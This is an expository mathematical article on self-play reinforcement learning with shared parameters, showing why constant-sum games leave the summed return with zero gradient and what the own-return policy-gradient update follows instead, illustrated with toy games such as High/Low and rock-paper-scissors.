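# Why constant-sum rewards give self-play with shared parameters no joint objective

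## One network in both seats: the setting and the notation

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. Usually the program acts in an environment that someone else has built, such as a maze, a simulated robot or a fixed opponent. In self-play, as Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), the program also serves as the environment, so the opponent improves whenever the program does.

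The method is decades old. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) described a neural network that learned backgammon from the outcomes of games against itself and, by his account, greatly surpassed every earlier backgammon program. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch over 4.9 million games in three days, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. Since 2024, researchers have also applied self-play to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces that work from adversarial word games to tic-tac-toe, simple poker and negotiation. Researchers mostly hope that practice at games will improve the models' general reasoning, including in mathematics.

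*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) uses "self-play" for any algorithm that interacts with copies of itself, even if each copy learns separately. In the narrower case of self-play with shared parameters, a single network with one list of adjustable numbers θ (its parameters) chooses the moves for both sides and learns from both.

### From an episode to an update

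An episode is one play of the game from start to end. A seat is one of the positions in the game, such as first mover or second mover; call them seat 1 and seat 2. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, give a training loop for language models that is typical of the recent work:

1. The program starts a game and gives the network the current position, together with a label for the seat whose turn it is.
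2. The network computes a probability for each possible action, and the program draws one action at random from those probabilities. In a language model the action is a whole written response, with the move at the end of it.
3. The game engine applies the move. The same network, now with the other seat's label in its input, produces the reply, and so on until the game ends.
4. The engine works out a return for each seat, for instance 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
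5. After a batch of games, the program works out which change to θ would make each action more likely, and weights that change by the return of the seat that took the action. It adds up the weighted changes and moves θ a small distance in the resulting direction.
6. The new θ takes over both seats for the next batch.

The network's policy is the rule that turns a position into action probabilities. The seat label lets one network have two policies, since it can respond differently to the same board as first mover and as second. Some games don't need a label. In chess, one can swap the two sides' pieces in the input and use the same policy for either player (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Liu and colleagues give two practical reasons for sharing one network between the seats: it takes less memory than two networks, and any improvement in one seat immediately gives the other seat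 a stronger opponent.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero implement step 5 differently. They run a look-ahead search during play and train the network on the moves the search finds. The language-model systems mostly use the weighting by returns, which is the policy gradient.

### Returns that add up to a constant

A seat's return is the total reward it receives in one episode, written R1 for seat 1 and R2 for seat 2. In many games all the reward arrives at the end, so the return is that final reward.

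A game is constant-sum if R1 + R2 equals the same number c in every episode, regardless of how the seats play or what happens by chance. Zero-sum is the case c = 0. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat both zero-sum and constant-sum rewards as the fully competitive case, and for most purposes the difference doesn't matter. Chess scored as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss has c = 1, and subtracting 1/2 from every score makes it zero-sum.

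Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme, in which every seat receives the same reward. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards, so the seats' interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

### The High/Low game

Readers can check most of what follows by hand in a very small game. Each of two seats picks High or Low without seeing the other's pick. High beats Low, and if the picks match, a fair coin decides the winner. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the game is constant-sum with c = 1.

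Suppose seat 1 plays High with probability p and seat 2 plays High with probability q. There are four possible pairs of picks:

| Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Probability of this pair | Seat 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | pq | 1/2 |
| High | Low | p(1 − q) | 1 |
| Low | High | (1 − p)q | 0 |
| Low | Low | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1/2 |

Multiply the last two columns row by row and add:

pq/2 + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2

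= pq/2 + p − pq + 1/2 − p/2 − q/2 + pq/2

= 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

The pq terms cancel, so seat 1 wins with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/2. (Murphy gives the general formula for any game with two seats and two actions, which reduces to this one when the payoffs are 1/2, 1, 0 and 1/2.) Because the return is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, seat 1's chance of winning is also its average return. Seat 2's average return is 1/2 − (p − q)/2.

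The "network" for this game has a single parameter θ, and it plays High with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. At θ = 0 it plays High half the time, and at θ = 1 about 73% of the time. A useful fact about the logistic function is that its slope at any point is p(1 − p). The network has no seat label, so in self-play p and q are always equal.

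### Why one network needs two parameter slots

J1(x, y) is the average return of seat 1 when seat 1 uses parameters x and seat 2 uses parameters y, and J2(x, y) is the average return of seat 2 in the same match. Both arguments are needed because a seat's result depends on its opponent's play as well as its own. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on language models in social games, likewise averages each player's return over both players' policies. In self-play with shared parameters, both seats use the same parameters θ, so x = y = θ.

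The notation uses two arguments for one network because θ affects seat 1's return in two ways. It changes how seat 1 plays and how seat 1's opponent plays. The training update gives seat 1 credit only for its own play, which cannot be written with a single symbol for both seats' parameters.

In High/Low, if both slots hold the same θ from the start, p − q is zero, so J1(θ, θ) = 1/2 for every θ and its slope is zero everywhere. If the slots are kept separate and x varies while y stays fixed, the average return is 1/2 + (p − q)/2. Its slope with respect to p is 1/2, so seat 1 gains by playing High more often, which the slope of J1(θ, θ) doesn't show. The slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so J1 rises with x at the rate p(1 − p)/2, which is 1/8 at θ = 0.

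Write ∂1 for the gradient with respect to the first slot alone and ∂2 for the gradient with respect to the second slot alone. (A gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter.) These are partial gradients. One takes them first and sets x = y = θ afterwards. Li and colleagues describe the same procedure in terms of code: each seat in turn is the learner, and it plays a copy of the current network through which the program passes no gradient. The full update adds the two learners' gradients,

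g = ∂1J1 + ∂2J2, evaluated at x = y = θ.

Call this the own-return update, since each seat's actions get credit only for that seat's return.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

A training program usually can't compute J1, because a game with long written responses has far too many possible episodes to list. The policy gradient lets the program estimate the gradient of J1 from the games it has played.

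Take seat 1's average return as a sum over possible actions: the probability of each action times the return that follows. Only the probabilities depend on x. The gradient of the sum is therefore the gradient of each probability times the return. The gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P, so the whole expression becomes a sum weighted by P once more, which is to say an average:

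∂1J1 = average of [ R1 × gradient of log P(seat 1's actions) ].

The gradient of seat 1's expected return is an average over games, so it can be estimated by playing some games, multiplying the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return, and taking the mean. In a game with many moves, the log-probabilities of seat 1's moves are added together. The probabilities of the opponent's moves and the dice rolls drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on x. Murphy gives the full derivation for a single learner, and the simplest algorithm based on it is called REINFORCE.

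In High/Low the log-probability gradient is 1 − p if seat 1 picked High and −p if it picked Low. Seat 1's average return is 1 − q/2 after High and (1 − q)/2 after Low, a gap of exactly 1/2. The policy gradient is then

p(1 − p)(1 − q/2) − (1 − p)p(1 − q)/2 = p(1 − p)/2,

the same slope as before.

Single games give very noisy estimates of this average. A common remedy is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the return before the multiplication. Li and colleagues state that b must not depend on the actions whose gradient it multiplies. Under that condition, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and so does b times their gradients. In High/Low, b contributes b × p(1 − p) from High and −b × (1 − p)p from Low, which cancel.

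The baseline does change the noise. In one game at θ = 0 without a baseline, a win for seat 1 contributes 1/2 if it played High and −1/2 if it played Low, and a loss contributes nothing. The average is 1/8 and the variance is 7/64. With b = 1/2, a win with High or a loss with Low contributes 1/4, and a win with Low or a loss with High contributes −1/4. The average is still 1/8, but the variance falls to 3/64.

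A good baseline is usually close to the seat's expected return. Many games favour the first mover, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average for each game and seat. Otherwise, the first mover's actions would tend to look good and the second mover's bad merely because of their seats.

### What counts as a joint objective

Suppose the two seats were partners who cared equally about each other's returns. They would try to raise the summed return

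S(θ) = J1(θ, θ) + J2(θ, θ).

Both slots move together here because we are asking what happens when the network changes, and the same network plays both seats. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard model of cooperation in which agents with different rewards maximise the team average. With two seats that average is S/2, so any change that raises the average also raises S.

A joint objective is a summed return that some change to θ can raise. Self-play in a constant-sum game has none, because no change to θ raises R1 + R2 on average. Li and colleagues make this point briefly when they explain that they define the learner's objective separately for each seat because the two seats' returns average to zero.

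The equal weights matter because a shared network can raise one seat's return by playing badly in the other. If the High/Low network had a seat label and one parameter for each seat, it could play High almost always in seat 1 and Low almost always in seat 2, and seat 1 would win nearly every game. Seat 1's return is not a joint objective in the sense above, since seat 2 loses exactly what seat 1 gains.

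Whether the two seats have a joint objective is a separate question from whether the network learns anything. The network can learn even when one side's gain is the other's loss, as TD-Gammon did in becoming a strong backgammon player. In High/Low, each seat does better by playing High more often, whatever the other seat does, and the own-return update pushes θ upwards even though the two seats still have only one point to share.

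The other is the trained network's goals, if it has any. S doesn't describe these goals. It is a function that an analyst writes down from the rules of the game and the network's action probabilities. A language model also comes to self-play with habits from its earlier training on text, which may include helping whoever is on the other side of a conversation. If the returns of a game supply no joint objective, the two seats have no common score to raise, but the trained network may still be inclined to cooperate with its copy.

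## The proof that the summed return has zero gradient

In a constant-sum game, R1 + R2 = c in every episode. Suppose seat 1 uses parameters x and seat 2 uses parameters y, and average both sides of that equation over all the episodes the two could produce. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of c is c, so

J1(x, y) + J2(x, y) = c for all x and y.

The left-hand side has the same value for every x and y, so its slope is zero in every direction. This includes the directions in which x and y change together and stay equal, as they do in self-play. Setting x = y = θ gives S(θ) = J1(θ, θ) + J2(θ, θ) = c, so the gradient of S is zero at every θ.

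This completes the proof. J1 and J2 both respond to changes in play, but their sum has zero gradient because any change in one is offset by an equal and opposite change in the other.

### The four terms

A small change to θ changes both slots of J1 and both slots of J2. By the chain rule, the gradient of S is the sum of four partial gradients:

gradient of S = ∂1J1 + ∂2J1 + ∂1J2 + ∂2J2, at x = y = θ.

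The two terms with ∂1 are the effects of seat 1's play on the two returns. Their sum is the gradient of J1 + J2 with respect to the first slot. Since J1 + J2 is always c, ∂1J1 + ∂1J2 = 0, and seat 2 loses whatever seat 1 gains by playing differently. The same holds for seat 2's play, so ∂2J1 + ∂2J2 = 0.

In High/Low, where J1 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2 and J2 = 1/2 − (p − q)/2, the four terms at θ = 0 are:

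| Term | Whose play changes | Whose return changes | Value at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂1J1 | Seat 1 | Seat 1 | 1/8 |
| ∂2J1 | Seat 2 | Seat 1 | −1/8 |
| ∂1J2 | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | −1/8 |
| ∂2J2 | Seat 2 | Seat 2 | 1/8 |

The terms sum to zero. At any other θ, p(1 − p)/2 replaces 1/8 and they cancel in the same way.

The two J1 terms in this table also cancel each other, but only because High/Low treats both seats alike. If seat 1 instead wins every tie, seat 2 wins only when it plays High and seat 1 plays Low, so J2 = (1 − p)q and J1 = 1 − (1 − p)q. For a network that plays High three quarters of the time (θ is about 1.1), the slope of the logistic function is 3/16, so ∂1J1 = 9/64 and ∂2J1 = −3/64, while ∂1J2 = −9/64 and ∂2J2 = 3/64. All four still add to zero. But seat 1's return in self-play now rises with θ, at a rate of 9/64 − 3/64 = 3/32, because raising θ makes the network tie with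 itself more often. Seat 2's return falls at the same rate.

### The published proof for symmetric games

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result in an appendix to *Best Response Shaping*. They want to train agents that cooperate with partners who cooperate back, and part of the training uses self-play to raise seat 1's return by changing the play of both seats. In the notation used here, this part follows the gradient of J1(θ, θ), which is ∂1J1 + ∂2J1. The appendix derives the effect of following this gradient in a lemma, a proposition and a corollary.

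Lemma D.1 concerns symmetric games, in which swapping the players swaps their returns and changes nothing else. In such a game, an agent that plays itself has the same expected return in both seats, that is, J1(θ, θ) = J2(θ, θ). To prove this, Aghajohari and colleagues match each episode with its mirror image, in which the two seats have exchanged positions and actions. The same policy plays both seats, so an episode and its mirror image are equally likely, provided each starting position is as likely as its own mirror image. In High/Low, for example, "seat 1 High, seat 2 Low" and "seat 1 Low, seat 2 High" both have probability p(1 − p). Seat 1's return in an episode is seat 2's return in the mirror image, so both seats have the same average return over all episodes.

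The lemma requires both a symmetric game and a network that plays the same way in both seats. A network that reads a seat label can play High in seat 1 and Low in seat 2. The mirror image of that episode is then much less likely than the original, and the two seats' expected returns differ.

In Proposition D.2, they show that for a symmetric game the gradient of J1(θ, θ) is proportional to the gradient of the summed return. The argument goes like this:

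1. Write the gradient of J1(θ, θ) as a policy gradient. Since θ sets the action probabilities of both seats, the log-probability gradients of both seats' actions appear, each multiplied by R1.
2. By the lemma, J1(θ, θ) and J2(θ, θ) are equal for every θ, so J1 is half of J1 + J2. One can replace R1 with R1 + R2 and keep a factor of 1/2.
3. Separate the changes that come through seat 1's play from those that come through seat 2's. This gives the four terms above, again with the factor of 1/2.

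So an agent that maximises its own return against itself is doing the same thing as two agents that share their rewards. This can be useful when the game leaves room for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Aghajohari and colleagues use, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0. They play six rounds, but one is enough here. If the seats cooperate with probabilities p and q, the expected returns are

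J1 = −2 − p + 2q and J2 = −2 − q + 2p.

With a single logistic parameter at θ = 0, the four terms are −1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/4, in the same order as the table. They add up to 1/2, so this game does have a joint objective. In self-play each seat's return is −2 + p, so both returns rise as the network cooperates more.

Corollary D.3 is the zero-sum case. The two seats' rewards sum to zero at every step of the game, and discounting reduces later rewards by the same factor for both seats, so R1 + R2 = 0 in every episode. By Proposition D.2, the gradient of J1(θ, θ) is therefore zero. The same holds if the returns sum to any other constant c, since the gradient of a constant is zero.

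The lemma and the proposition require symmetry because they connect one seat's return to the sum. The step from R1 + R2 = 0 to a zero gradient for the sum does not use symmetry, so only readers who care about J1(θ, θ), and not just S, need those two results. In the main text, Aghajohari and colleagues write that their self-play update has no effect in zero-sum games, without repeating the word "symmetric". The corollary includes the word, and High/Low with seat 1 winning ties shows why it is needed. Subtracting 1/2 from each return makes that game zero-sum, yet seat 1's return still has a slope of 3/32.

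The corollary also has a shorter proof. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define a symmetric zero-sum game as a function φ that scores one network against another, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). For example, φ(v, w) could be v's probability of beating w, minus 1/2. If both networks are w, then φ(w, w) = −φ(w, w), so φ(w, w) = 0, whether w is a world-class Go network or one that plays at random.

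### Other ways of searching

S has the same value for all parameters, so no optimiser can raise it, including methods that take big steps or never compute a gradient. This is stronger than a zero gradient at a single point, which can also occur at a maximum or minimum of a function that varies.

Evolution strategies are one such method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train language models with billions of parameters. In each round they made copies of the model (30 were enough) and added random noise to each copy's parameters. They scored the copies, then moved the original model towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning method they compared reached 32.5%.

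Suppose we applied this method to a constant-sum game and scored each copy by the summed return when it plays itself. Every copy would score c. Qiu and colleagues normalise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which here gives zero divided by zero. A program that guards against division by zero would leave θ unchanged. Without the normalisation, every noise vector would get the same weight c, and θ would move at random. Playing more games per copy wouldn't help, because every game gives exactly c.

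Selecting checkpoints (saved versions of the network) by summed return fails for the same reason. All checkpoints get the same summed return when they play themselves. Matches between different checkpoints do distinguish them, but only through one side's score. In High/Low, the network with θ = 1 beats the network with θ = 0 about 62% of the time, but the two returns still add up to 1.

It also follows that no change to the network can raise both expected returns, since one can only go up if the other goes down. Unequal weights don't get around this. If a developer gives seat 1 weight a and seat 2 weight b, then

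aJ1 + bJ2 = (a − b)J1 + bc,

so the weighted total can vary, but raising it just means favouring the seat with the larger weight.

The proof covers only the sum of the players' returns, so it doesn't rule out other joint objectives. For example, two chess players could both try to maximize the lower of their two scores. They would then share the goal of a draw, which gives each side 1/2. Ordinary win-or-lose training doesn't reward this, but a different training program could.

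### What the proof does not need

The equation J1(x, y) + J2(x, y) = c holds for every x and every y, so the proof doesn't need much else.

The proof holds without symmetry, perfect information or good play. Generative adversarial networks pit a network that produces fake images against one that tries to tell them from real ones. Balduzzi and colleagues leave this game out of their theory because the two networks have different jobs, but it is zero-sum, so the summed return still has zero gradient. Poker players hide their cards, but in a two-player game without a house fee, one player's winnings are still the other's losses. Two networks that move at random also get returns that sum to exactly c.

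Shared parameters are not necessary either. Two separate networks, with x and y free to differ, have no joint objective in a constant-sum game.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows this more generally by splitting any two-player payoff table into a competitive part and a team part. The competitive part gives seat 1 (R1 − R2)/2 and seat 2 the negative of that. The team part gives both seats (R1 + R2)/2. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains the reason this split is unique. A game that is zero-sum and also gives both players the same payoff must give zero everywhere, so nothing can be moved from one part to the other.

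In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers.

| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits | Team part, for each vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 |
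| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does. If both go there, they make $400 in total, but they could make $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport instead. The team part varies from row to row, so the vendors can gain by working together.

In a constant-sum game, the team part is c/2 in every row. In High/Low, it is 1/2 for all four pairs of picks. The summed return S is twice the average of the team part, so S stays the same however the seats choose their actions and whether or not they share a network.

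### Why sharing still matters

With two separate networks, changing one network changes the play of one seat. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) loses this separation when it moves to shared parameters, because one can no longer take a derivative with respect to one player's parameters alone. The two-slot notation still lets us write such a derivative, but updating θ changes the play of both seats.

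This could have been a route to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a seat that cooperates more loses 1/4 through its own play and gains 1/2 if the other seat does the same. Neither seat can get that 1/2 by changing alone. One step in a shared θ changes both, and each comes out ahead by 1/4. (The usual own-return update ignores the 1/2, so sharing a network makes the cooperative step possible but doesn't make training take it.)

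In High/Low, a step in a shared θ also changes how both seats play. Each seat gains 1/8 from its own play and loses 1/8 because the copy it plays against has improved just as much. The seats are as tightly coupled as in the prisoner's dilemma, so one step could have advanced a common goal for both if there had been one.

### Is the result trivial?

One could object that the derivative of a constant is zero and nobody needs a theorem to know it. That seems right about the algebra. But people can easily apply it to the wrong function, and at least three functions are in play:

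- S(θ), the summed return, is constant whenever R1 + R2 is.
- J1(θ, θ), seat 1's return in self-play, is constant if, in addition, the game is symmetric and the network plays both seats the same way.
- J1(x, y) with y held fixed, seat 1's return against a frozen opponent, is usually not constant, and ordinary training relies on its slope.

A network can still learn from self-play even though the summed return has zero gradient. Seat 1's return also changes during training if seat 1 wins the ties.

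The cancellation also affects how people build training programs. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. They train a model to solve zero-sum games given as payoff tables, and each response contains a strategy for each player. One natural design would score each response twice, with r for the row player and −r for the column player. They prove that if both scores are normalised in the same group, their contributions cancel exactly in every batch, because both scores multiply the log-probability gradient of the same text. The only gradient left comes from a separate penalty, if the program has one, for drifting away from the original model. So they chose a reward that is higher the less either player could gain by switching strategy.

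Nie and colleagues limit their theorem to this design and exclude self-play with separate copies of the policy. In the ordinary training loop, the two seats produce different actions, so their contributions needn't cancel, even though S has zero gradient there too.

Anyone who uses the one-line proof therefore has to check the rewards the training program gives, not just the rules of the game. Chess is constant-sum, but if the program also deducts a little from the reward of a player who attempts an illegal move, the two returns no longer always add up to the same number, and the network can raise their sum by attempting fewer illegal moves.

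## What the training update follows instead

A network can learn from self-play in a constant-sum game because the training program doesn't follow the gradient of S. That gradient has four terms, and the own-return update keeps two of them:

g = ∂1J1 + ∂2J2, at x = y = θ.

It leaves out ∂2J1 and ∂1J2, the effects of each seat's play on the other seat's return. In a constant-sum game ∂2J2 = −∂2J1, so the update becomes

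g = ∂1J1 − ∂2J1.

The program therefore moves θ both in the direction that raises seat 1's return through seat 1's play and in the direction that lowers seat 1's return through seat 2's play.

In High/Low at θ = 0, ∂1J1 is 1/8 and ∂2J1 is −1/8, so g = 1/4. At any other θ it is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so training always pushes the network towards High. If the steps are small, one can solve for the whole run. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. A network that starts at θ = 0 then satisfies

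e^θ − e^(−θ) + 2θ = t,

so it plays High 90% of the time at t ≈ 13 and 99% of the time at t ≈ 108.

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2020) gives a version of the update with a visible minus sign. Its method usually trains two networks and corrects each player's step for the step its opponent is about to take. An appendix adapts the method to one network playing both seats. The adapted method moves the parameters up the gradient of seat 1's return through seat 1's actions, then down the gradient of the same return through seat 2's actions. For small steps, the corrections become negligible and the two moves add up to ∂1J1 − ∂2J1.

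Some constant-sum games leave a shared network with nothing to learn. In matching pennies, each seat shows one side of a coin. Seat 1 wins if the sides match, and seat 2 wins if they differ. Suppose a network with one parameter θ and no seat label shows heads with probability p in both seats. If p is above 1/2, seat 1 gains from showing more heads, and seat 2 gains just as much from showing fewer. Their contributions to the update cancel, so g = 0 for every θ. This happens because the network has no seat label. With one, it could change its play in the two seats in different directions.

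### What SPIRAL's equation computes

Liu and colleagues present the update of their SPIRAL system as the gradient of a single function J(θ). With the seats numbered 1 and 2, their first equation is

∇J(θ) = average of [ R1 × gradient of log P(seat 1's actions) + R2 × gradient of log P(seat 2's actions) ],

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the average also runs over the games in the training set. By the policy gradient formula, the part with R1 is ∂1J1 and the part with R2 is ∂2J2. The right-hand side is therefore g.

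The left-hand side is harder to justify. The table compares the weight each seat's log-probability gradient actually gets with the weight it would get if J were one of the obvious candidates.

| Update | Weight on seat 1's actions | Weight on seat 2's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of S(θ) | R1 + R2 | R1 + R2 |
| Gradient of J1(θ, θ) | R1 | R1 |
| SPIRAL's equation | R1 | R2 |

SPIRAL's games are zero-sum, so the weights for S are zero in every episode. The gradient of J1(θ, θ) would reward seat 2 for losing. The program computes neither the gradient of S nor the gradient of J1(θ, θ).

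The label doesn't harm training, since the program uses the right-hand side. But a reader who takes it literally will look for a function J that increases during training, whereas the sum of the two returns never increases. Liu and colleagues themselves write that one model is optimising for opposing objectives. The later system in *Breaking the Impasse* also credits each role's turns with that role's own return, minus a baseline.

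In GameSmith (October 2026), Li and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each seat its own objective. They then sum the two gradients, which again gives g.

One can write down the function that this procedure climbs. Let θt be the network after t steps and let x be a candidate to replace it. Then g is the gradient, at x = θt, of

Lt(x) = J1(x, θt) + J2(θt, x).

Lt(x) is the candidate's return in seat 1 plus its return in seat 2, each against the frozen current network. It differs from S because the two returns come from different matches. In High/Low, Lt(x) is 1 plus the candidate's probability of High minus the current network's. If the current network plays High half the time, a candidate that plays High 73% of the time scores 1.23. Once the candidate replaces the current network, it also becomes the opponent, and its score falls back to 1.

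The program has a new objective at every step. In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as a sequence of objectives that the algorithm sets for itself. Each objective is an ordinary single-agent problem because, as Murphy notes, one can treat the other player as part of the environment.

### A common part and a competitive part

The own-return update also makes sense in games that are not constant-sum, and there it does contain some of the gradient of S. To see how much, let D = J1 − J2 be the difference between the two returns. At x = y = θ,

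∇S = ∂1J1 + ∂2J1 + ∂1J2 + ∂2J2,

∂1D − ∂2D = ∂1J1 − ∂2J1 − ∂1J2 + ∂2J2.

Adding the two lines cancels ∂2J1 and ∂1J2 and leaves 2∂1J1 + 2∂2J2, which is 2g. Hence

g = ½∇S + ½(∂1D − ∂2D).

The common part, ½∇S, pulls the network towards a higher total across both seats. The competitive part, ½(∂1D − ∂2D), pulls each seat towards beating the other. This split is the gradient version of the one Kalai and Kalai apply to a payoff table.

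Here are both parts at θ = 0 for three games. The first two are High/Low and the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. In the third, each seat gets 1 if both pick High, and 0 otherwise.

| Game | Common part | Competitive part | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| High/Low | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 |
| Both get 1 if both pick High | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, θ sets the probability of cooperating. The common part raises this probability, but the competitive part lowers it three times as strongly, so the network learns to defect. Ordinary self-play can therefore lower the joint objective in a game that has one.

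Constant-sum rewards make ∇S zero at every θ, so the common part of g vanishes. This leaves only the competitive part, which depends only on the difference between the returns.

### Which seat gains during training

S stays fixed in a constant-sum game, but the split between the seats can change. Write a for ∂1J1 and b for ∂2J1. The gradient of seat 1's return in self-play, J1(θ, θ), is a + b. The update moves θ in the direction a − b. For small steps, seat 1's return therefore changes at the rate

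(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²,

or |∂1J1|² − |∂2J1|² in full. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of a's entries.) Seat 2's return changes at the opposite rate. Seat 1 gains if its return is more sensitive to its own play than to its opponent's.

In High/Low both sensitivities are p(1 − p)/2, so neither seat gains. The version in which seat 1 wins every tie is more interesting. There J1 = 1 − (1 − p)q, which gives ∂1J1 = p²(1 − p) and ∂2J1 = −p(1 − p)². Subtracting, g = p(1 − p), exactly as in the original game. The new rule for ties leaves the update alone and changes only who benefits:

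| Probability of High | g | Seat 1's return | Rate of change of seat 1's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/16 | 13/16 | −9/512 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3/16 | 13/16 | 9/512 |

The network moves steadily towards High, the better pick in both seats, while seat 1's return falls from 13/16 to 3/4 and then climbs back. Anyone who judged this run by seat 1's win rate would conclude that the network got worse and then recovered. Win rates within self-play show which seat the current style of play favours. Measuring whether the network has improved requires a fixed opponent, such as an old checkpoint.

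The formula assumes plain gradient steps. Many programs, including SPIRAL, use the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's step separately and adds momentum. The scaling alone would only put weights on the squares in the formula. With momentum, the formula no longer holds exactly, because each step also depends on earlier gradients.

### Games with a skill function

The objective Lt changes at every step. In some games, though, one fixed function goes up throughout training. Suppose that

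J1(x, y) = c/2 + f(x) − f(y)

for some function f. Then ∂1J1 = ∇f and ∂2J1 = −∇f, so g = 2∇f(θ). Training climbs f, which one can think of as skill. High/Low has this form with f equal to half the probability of High. It does so because the pq terms cancelled in the first calculation of J1. If one had survived, the value of High would have depended on the opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive when a player's expected payoff is its own f minus its opponent's. The direction that improves results fastest is then the same against every opponent. A network with higher f beats one with lower f on average, so f is an objective for the network. It is not a joint objective for the two seats in self-play, because they share the parameters θ and each seat's expected payoff, f(θ) − f(θ), is always zero.

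The Elo system for rating chess players uses a slightly looser model, in which the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this kind monotonic and use them to explain why self-play works better than a fixed opponent. Against a much weaker player, the curve is nearly flat, so a small improvement barely changes the probability of winning. With the logistic function, the slope at a rating gap of 5 is about 1/38 of the slope at zero. In self-play the gap is always zero, where the curve is steepest, so g is again a constant times ∇f.

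For most games nobody can write f down, and it may not exist. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, point out that there is no reason to expect the players' combined gradients to be the gradient of a single function. To check whether they are, they use a table of how each component of the update changes with each parameter. If the update is a gradient, the table must be symmetric, meaning that parameter 2 has the same effect on component 1 as parameter 1 has on component 2. Any table splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which the two effects are equal and opposite. Games with only the symmetric part are potential games, where gradient steps climb or descend one function. They call games with only the antisymmetric part Hamiltonian, after the equations of motion in physics, because the update moves the parameters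 in orbits and conserves a quantity similar to energy. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use the same split in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*.

*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) applies this test to self-play with one set of parameters. It studies symmetric zero-sum games and the gradient of a player's result against an exact copy of itself. In these games, g is twice this gradient. Cebra and Strang show that the gradient's antisymmetric part comes entirely from interactions between the two players' parameters. The gradient can't have an antisymmetric part when a network has only one parameter, so any change to the High/Low network's parameter had to increase some function of that parameter.

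A constant sum doesn't determine whether the players' updates descend a single function. In one of the zero-sum examples in the 2018 paper, two players have losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²). The first player controls x and reduces its loss by moving x towards zero, while the second controls y and reduces its loss by moving y away from zero. Together they descend the single function x² − y², so this zero-sum game is also a potential game.

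### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has no such function. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and let the parameters of the network be its probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, written (r, p, s). Against a copy of itself, rock earns s − p on average, since it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These three numbers are ∂1J1. The game is symmetric, so seat 2 contributes the same again and

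g = 2(s − p, r − s, p − r).

At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the update is (−0.2, 0.6, −0.4). The network plays too much rock, so training makes paper more likely and scissors, which lose to rock, less likely. The update's components sum to zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Now compare the update with the network's position relative to the balanced strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference is (1/6, −1/30, −2/15). Multiplying this by the update entry by entry gives −1/30 − 1/50 + 4/75 = 0, so the two are at right angles. The same calculation gives zero at every other mixture, so for very small steps the network circles the balanced strategy at a constant distance. A full circle takes about 1.8 units of training time, and on the way the network passes through these mixtures:

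| Point on the circle | Rock, paper, scissors | Average score against the starting network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |
| One third | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Two thirds | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.07 |
| Full circle | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |

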